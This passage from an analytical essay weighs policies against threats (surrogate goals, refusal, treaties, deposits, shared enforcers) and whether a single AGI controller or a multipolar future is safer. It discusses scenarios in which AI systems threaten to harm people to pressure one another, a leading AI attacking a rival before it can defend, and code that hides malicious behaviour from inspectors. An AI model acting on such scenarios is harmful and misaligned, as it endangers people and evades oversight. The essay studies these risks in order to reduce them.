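If a target refuses to give in, threatening it brings no reward, but anyone who carries out the threat anyway still does the full harm. A surrogate goal prevents that harm, but threats are still rewarded, so they continue and the target keeps giving in. A target can combine the two fully, as Baumann suggests, or increase its refusals only for threats against its real goal, as Oesterheld and colleagues suggest.

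The worked example gives a rough comparison. The target loses 4 units if it concedes and 10 if a threat is carried out, and without any policy it refuses 30 per cent of threats. Suppose it faces 100 potential threateners. Two always threaten and always follow through after a refusal, while the other 98 threaten only when they stand to gain. The surrogate goal convinces 95 per cent of the 98 but deflects only half of the threats from the other two, who take less notice of the target's policies.

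| Policy | Threats | Concessions | Harm to the real goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 280 | 300 |
| Refuse all threats | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Surrogate goal only | 100 | 280 | 18 |
| Surrogate goal, and refuse all threats against the real goal | 95 | 263 | 10 |
| Surrogate goal, and refuse all threats of either kind | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The target does best by adopting a surrogate goal and refusing every demand. But this only halves the harm compared with refusal alone, because a threatener who ignores one policy is likely to ignore the other. If the surrogate goal had worked as well on the two threateners who ignore refusal as on the rest, the harm would have fallen to 1.

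Full refusal also makes the surrogate goal harder to believe. A target that ignores every threat to make a platinum sphere may dread the sphere and refuse on principle, or may never have cared about spheres. A stubborn threatener who suspects the goal is fake will threaten something the target does care about.

A target that refuses only threats against the real goal gives up 263 units in concessions and prevents no more harm. The advantage is that most threateners still expect to gain 2.5 units, as before, so they have little new reason to punish the target or rush to commit first.

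### The loss that would remain

In the earlier formula, executed threats do harm worth f × w, where f is the share of resources that goes into them and w is the harm per unit compared with the good it could have done. Suppose the policies cover a share c of executed threats and remove a share e of the harm from those they cover. The remaining loss is

f × w × (1 − c × e).

With f at 2 per cent, and the best feasible future worth 1, the results are:

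| Share of threats covered (c) | Share of their harm removed (e) | Loss at w = 20 | Loss at w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.4 |

All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true values, but they show how much depends on w. At w = 20, policies that cover 90 per cent of threats and remove 95 per cent of their harm turn a grave loss into a modest one. At w = 1,000, they remove the same proportion, but the remaining loss is almost three times the value of the best future. Even if the policies prevented all the harm from the threats they cover, the tenth they miss would still cause a loss of 2. For the future to be better than nothing at this w, c × e would have to exceed 95 per cent, so if c and e were equal, each would have to be above about 97.5 per cent.

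The formula also treats the missed threats as no worse than the rest. If the missed tenth caused half of all the harm, the loss at w = 20 would fall only to 0.21. The formula holds f fixed too, although refusal might lower f and less harmful conflict might raise it. A rise seems tolerable, because with c at 90 per cent and e at 95 per cent, f would have to increase almost sevenfold before the policies did more harm than good.

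### Threats that the policies miss

Agents that want the harm itself are the hardest to deal with. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* considers an agent whose final goal is to make the target suffer some loss. The commenter argues that either someone else sent the agent or it is part of a hostile environment, which the target should treat as an adversary. The target can refuse to reward a sender, but if there is no sender, refusing achieves nothing and the target needs some form of defence.

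Strong defences might make threats matter less in general. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives a lasting advantage for defence as one thing that could stop competition from pushing the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such an advantage would let groups ignore their competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands could until farmers had ships to reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. But a group's defences protect only what it controls. If Alice mistreats animals in her own galaxies, an advantage for defence makes it harder for Bob to stop her.

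Other agents may be willing to adopt a policy but unable to prove that they have. Some writers expect advanced AIs to coordinate easily by sharing their code. Assadi replies that if those AIs resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from each other's code than people can learn by looking at a brain.

Programmers can hide malicious behaviour even in readable code. The Underhanded C Contest invites them to do this in code that looks innocent to experts. In 2015 the task was to write software for nuclear disarmament inspections, to compare an object with a trusted reference and report only whether it counted as a weapon. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a weapon. A state using it could have claimed credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping real ones. According to Assadi,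 a language that allows formal proofs about programs might have blocked this trick, but people could still misread what a proven program does.

The policies also don't cover agents that bound themselves to carry out real threats before the policies existed. As with lock-out, the remedy is to adopt the policies early. Early adoption can't help with commitments already made, or with a new power that commits before it has heard of the policies.

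### Treaties and shared enforcement

Powerful agents could also ban threats by treaty, or set up a shared enforcer to stop them, and otherwise remain independent. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say it isn't obvious that a legal system able to prevent such threats reliably would be "mutually agreeable and stable".

There are good reasons for the doubt, since agents with the best weapons would give up the most by agreeing, and any agent that later gained an advantage would have a reason to leave. The parties would also have to decide what to forbid. If they banned only threats, the enforcer would have to judge what counts as one, and so settle the same disputes over defaults that a committed refuser faces. If they banned the harmful acts, the enforcer could ignore motives, but groups could claim to abhor whatever their rivals wanted to do. The Forethought essay describes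 a similar problem with majority rule, where a majority could ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

Assadi takes the possibility of coordination without a world government more seriously, and draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of people who manage shared resources themselves. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. States have done something similar to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

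Threats would be harder to police than fishing spots. A fisher who finds someone else in his spot can complain. The target of a threat also knows about it but may prefer to give in quietly, and the animals or digital minds that would suffer if it were carried out may have no way to complain.

Deposits could help enforce a treaty. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums that they would lose by breaking it, and Assadi thinks the same could work for peace treaties. In the worked example, a threatener expects to gain 2.5 units. If it lost its deposit whenever it made a threat, any deposit above 2.5 would deter it. If only half of all threats were detected, the deposit would have to exceed 5. If it lost the deposit only when it carried out a threat, the deposit would have to exceed about 8.3, because most targets give in first.

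Somebody would have to hold the deposits and decide who had broken the treaty, though software might do part of this. Cryptographic escrow services that need no central institution already exist, but Assadi notes that so far they have typically been used for ransomware and other crimes. A tool that makes promises more reliable can also make extortion more reliable. Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggest that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement without further orders. Each side would have to trust that the other had hidden nothing in the design, and the Underhanded C Contest shows how hard that is to check.

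The parties could instead punish threateners themselves. If ten equal powers sign a treaty and one breaks it, the other nine can act together against it. But each of the nine would prefer to leave the fighting to the other eight. And if four break the treaty together, only six are left to oppose them.

### Whether the enforcer is itself a singleton

An enforcer with its own forces, strong enough to defeat any member, would avoid these problems, but it might also be a singleton. If no member could resist it, it could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, which is one of the conditions in Bostrom's definition. Whether it met the other condition, control over the major features of its domain, would depend on how much it left to the members, which might keep their own territory, taxes and laws.

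Even with a narrow mandate, the enforcer would have to be able to inspect every computer that could run a digital mind to make sure that nobody was mistreating one. Assadi discusses cryptographic methods that might one day let states reveal only what a negotiation requires. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Members might use them to show that they were obeying the ban without opening everything to inspection, but nobody has shown how to do this for something as hard to define as suffering.

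Assadi thinks the line between world government and strong coordination may be blurred. He uses the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence. The International Atomic Energy Agency falls well short of this, because it can give or withhold help with civilian nuclear power but can't use force. Global institutions that could enforce their decisions directly would be a world government. The United States from 1781 to 1789, when its states were loosely joined under the Articles of Confederation, is one case in between. Assadi is unsure whether it was one state or several, and a worldwide confederation would raise the same question.

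Whether the members can overrule the enforcer matters more to the argument about threats than what the enforcer is called. If they can disband it together, they have a remedy against abuse, but a large enough group could also disband it to start making threats again. If they can't, they live under a singleton with a limited job, which a defender of single control could fairly claim as a small victory. The danger of threats would then have justified central control over coercion, and perhaps over the inspections that go with it, but not a single authority over how everyone uses their resources.

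A temporary arrangement is another possibility. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all human work, might turn into a world government. Forethought argues that this strengthens the case for having several democratic governments run the project, under an agreement that they must renegotiate after a set number of years. Each government's voting power would be fixed, because a country could otherwise gain votes by creating vast numbers of digital citizens. Forethought holds these views weakly and does not claim that they outweigh every other consideration. A deadline would help stop a bad design from becoming permanent, but the power to harm others could again influence the terms when the governments renegotiated.

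### Why partial protection may not be enough

A defender of a single controller can accept that all these policies would help and still think them inadequate. If w is very high, the threats they fail to prevent are enough to ruin the future, and those threats are likely to come from the agents that nobody can reassure, verify or deter.

The policies must also keep working for as long as there are rivals. Suppose the policies have a 0.1 per cent chance each century of failing badly enough to ruin the future. Over 100,000 years, the chance of at least one such failure is about 63 per cent. Creating a single controller would instead concentrate much of the risk at the start.

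The odds could also get worse over time. Assadi argues that competition can change what agents value, because those with more useful goals outlast or outgrow the rest. If making threats is even slightly advantageous, agents that do it will gain resources, and others may copy them. Policies that covered 90 per cent of threats at first might later cover far fewer.

A single controller might not last either. Assadi points out that a world government that split up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth will remain habitable. AGI could make a single controller more durable. AI systems need not age, they can store exact copies of their goals, and their owners may be able to reset them if those goals drift. A controller built this way could keep the peace for an extremely long time.

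### Why one controller may be more dangerous

The same durability would protect a bad controller. Nobody could vote it out, outcompete it or wait for it to die, and it could keep restoring the values it started with. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that central control could lock in values that large parts of the world's population reject. Mistakes in a multipolar future may also last, but other powers can at least avoid copying them.

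Trying to create a single controller could also provoke the threats it is meant to end. Forethought suggests that countries outside the leading AGI project might threaten to go to war or cut off parts needed to make chips unless the project shared its model. If they expected the project to become a world government, they would be more likely to steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that rivals might strike first merely because a takeover looked likely.

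Forethought therefore recommends giving outsiders major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. But as with Fearon's rising state, outsiders would have little reason to believe those assurances unless the project could bind itself in a way they could check.

The case for a single controller might survive if the transition were too quick for threats to matter. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between two AIs, in which the leader ends up alone if it can attack before its rival has a defence. If the leader needs 6 days to attack, and the rival is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare, the rival's defence won't be ready until day 63, so the leader wins easily. However, the model assumes that the two sides can't bargain and that an attack on an unprepared rival always succeeds. Governments with nuclear weapons could issue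 threats long before the leader was ready to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively consider a multipolar outcome safer for humanity. Suppose each superintelligent AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. A single controller would then have a 10 per cent chance of being on people's side, but if there were many AIs, about a tenth would be on their side and could bargain for them. This advantage depends on persistent conflict between AIs being rare, because people could become casualties of their wars. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such conflict were likely enough, taking a one-time chance on a single AI might be safer. Threats make that more plausible, because other AIs could put pressure on an AI that cares about people by threatening to harm them.

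### Weighing the two

In Forethought's rough model of powerholders, if nobody made threats, a future with 10,000 powerholders would be worth about 43 per cent of the best future, while one with a single controller chosen at random would be worth almost nothing. With f at 2 per cent and no protective policies, executed threats would cancel that advantage if w were above about 22. If the policies covered 90 per cent of threats and removed 95 per cent of their harm, the threshold would be about 148. On these figures, the policies defeat the argument for a single controller over a wide range of moral views, but not for someone who thinks w is in the hundreds or thousands.

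Even that person has to consider what a bad controller might do. Let b be the chance that the controller turns out badly, and g the share of resources that it would then spend on things as bad as executed threats. The expected harm from the controller is b × g × w, and the expected harm from threats between rivals is f × w × (1 − c × e). Both include w, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Without the policies, the controller is the greater danger if b × g is above 2 per cent. If a bad controller would spend a tenth of its resources this way, b would have to be above 20 per cent. With the policies, b would only have to be above about 3 per cent.

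The defender's best reply is that a controller with nobody to threaten has no strategic reason to choose the worst harms available, whereas a threatener picks an act because the target abhors it. A controller would be more likely to cause suffering through indifference, for example by running digital workers without caring how they felt, and each unit of resources might then do much less harm. If each unit did a tenth as much harm, the critical chance of a bad controller would rise from about 3 per cent to about 29 per cent.
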